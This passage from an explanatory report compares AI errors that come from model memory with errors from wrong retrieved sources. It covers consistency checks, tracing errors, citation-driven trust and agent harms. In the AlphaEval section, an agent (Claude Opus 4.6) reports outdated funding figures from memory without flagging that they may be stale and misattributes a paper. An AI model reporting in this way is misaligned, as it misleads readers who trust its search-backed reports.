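| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Many errors from memory therefore repeat, and the check misses them. These results can't be compared directly with Julka's, because the models, questions and number of attempts differ. The argument that a wrong source makes errors more repetitive is sound when the search returns the same passages each time, but measuring the difference fairly would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without a source.

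Agreement between answers also doesn't test whether the passages support them. In the Osireion case, the retrieved text contradicted the answer, and a separate check of the passages caught the error. Julka tested a rule that accepted an answer only if the five attempts agreed and both the passages and the graph supported it. The rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, but 91.9% of those were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. A check against the passages would still pass an answer that accurately repeats a false document. Asking again is more useful if each attempt uses a different source, or at least a different search.

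### Tracing and repairing an error

When a grounded answer is wrong, an engineer can check what the model received. If the model wrongly tells a warehouse worker that shelf 4 is empty, the engineer can find the record it used and see that it describes the west room, not the room the worker asked about. People usually can't trace an answer from memory to the training text behind it, and an invented date may not come from any text at all.

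Checking what the model was given doesn't always reveal the source of a mistake, however. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading a passage with a planted false statement. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted statement, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. Comparing the wrong answers with the passage would therefore reveal the planted error in about 62% of them. Tracing a sensor error can be much harder, since the log may contain only normal-looking numbers. It took an accident investigation to link the faulty readings on Lion Air flight 610 to a repair shop in Florida.

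Errors in a source are also usually easier to fix than errors in a model's memory. Correcting a record fixes every later answer based on a fresh read of it, though copies in caches, search indexes and agents' notes may still be wrong. To correct a model's memory, its developer has to train it further or release a new version, and a company that only uses the model can't do either. It can instead ground the model by supplying a document with the right answer.

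Citations could also let readers find errors themselves, but readers seldom use them that way. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. Many may have wanted a quick answer that was not worth checking, so the figure doesn't show how people behave when more is at stake.

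Citations can also increase trust in an answer even when readers don't check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones unrelated to the answer. They trusted the answers less when they checked the citations. A wrong answer with a link may therefore be more persuasive than the same answer from memory, although it is also easier to disprove.

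### When the search fails and memory fills the gap

Some errors involve both grounding and memory. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial AI agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. One task involved the latest funding round of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. The search tools did not find current information, so Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures from an earlier round that it remembered from training.

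| | Correct | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round | Series F | Series D |
| Amount raised | $160 million | About $300 million |
| Company's value | $8 billion | About $3 billion |

The agent did not warn that the figures might be out of date. It made the same error in two products, Claude Code and Cursor, which is further evidence that errors from memory can repeat. Lu and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the failures in their technology research tasks to old knowledge used in this way. The share is approximate because they classified the failures themselves.

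The failed search was visible to the agent, but the person reading its report would see only ordinary figures. Readers may also trust such a report more than a chatbot's answer because they know the agent searched the web. A faithfulness check can easily catch this error, unlike one copied from a wrong document, because no retrieved passage supports the figures. The agent could also mark which statements come from a source and which from memory. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged uncertainty more often.

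An agent can also find the right source but report it wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 found a research paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University but attributed it to Tsinghua University and ByteDance, probably because it mixed up two search results. A reader who opened the paper would see the mistake at once.

### What the errors can lead to

The harm from an error depends largely on what the system can do. A chatbot without tools can give a false answer to someone who may still check it. An agent can itself act on the error, as those in StaleWorld did when they sent payments and messages to the wrong people. A long task also gives an error more chances to spread, whether it came from memory or from a source. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control their own searches, lists this compounding of errors among the main risks.

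A false fact that a model has learned can affect everyone who uses that model, while a wrong stock record affects only the systems that read it. But those systems may use the record to order goods or direct a robot within seconds. Because companies connect models to sources in order to act on current, specific facts, a wrong value from a source is more likely to have a direct effect. Agents also overlook a wrong value that looks normal much more often than they overlook an error message.

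| | Working from memory | Using a wrong or outdated source |
|---|---|---|
| How often errors occur | Most often on rare, private and recent facts | Depends on how often the source is wrong and whether the model resists it |
| Confidence | Often too high | Often too high, and sometimes higher than for correct answers from memory |
| Asking again | Invented details often vary, but many errors repeat | The error tends to repeat while the source stays the same |
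| Finding the cause | Rarely possible | Often possible if the system keeps a record of what the model received |
| Repair | More training, a new model or a source with the right answer | Correct the source and any copies, improve the search or recalibrate the sensor |
| Who is affected | Potentially every user of the model | Everyone whose system relies on that source |
| Typical harm | A reader believes a false answer | The same, or an agent or robot acts on the wrong thing |
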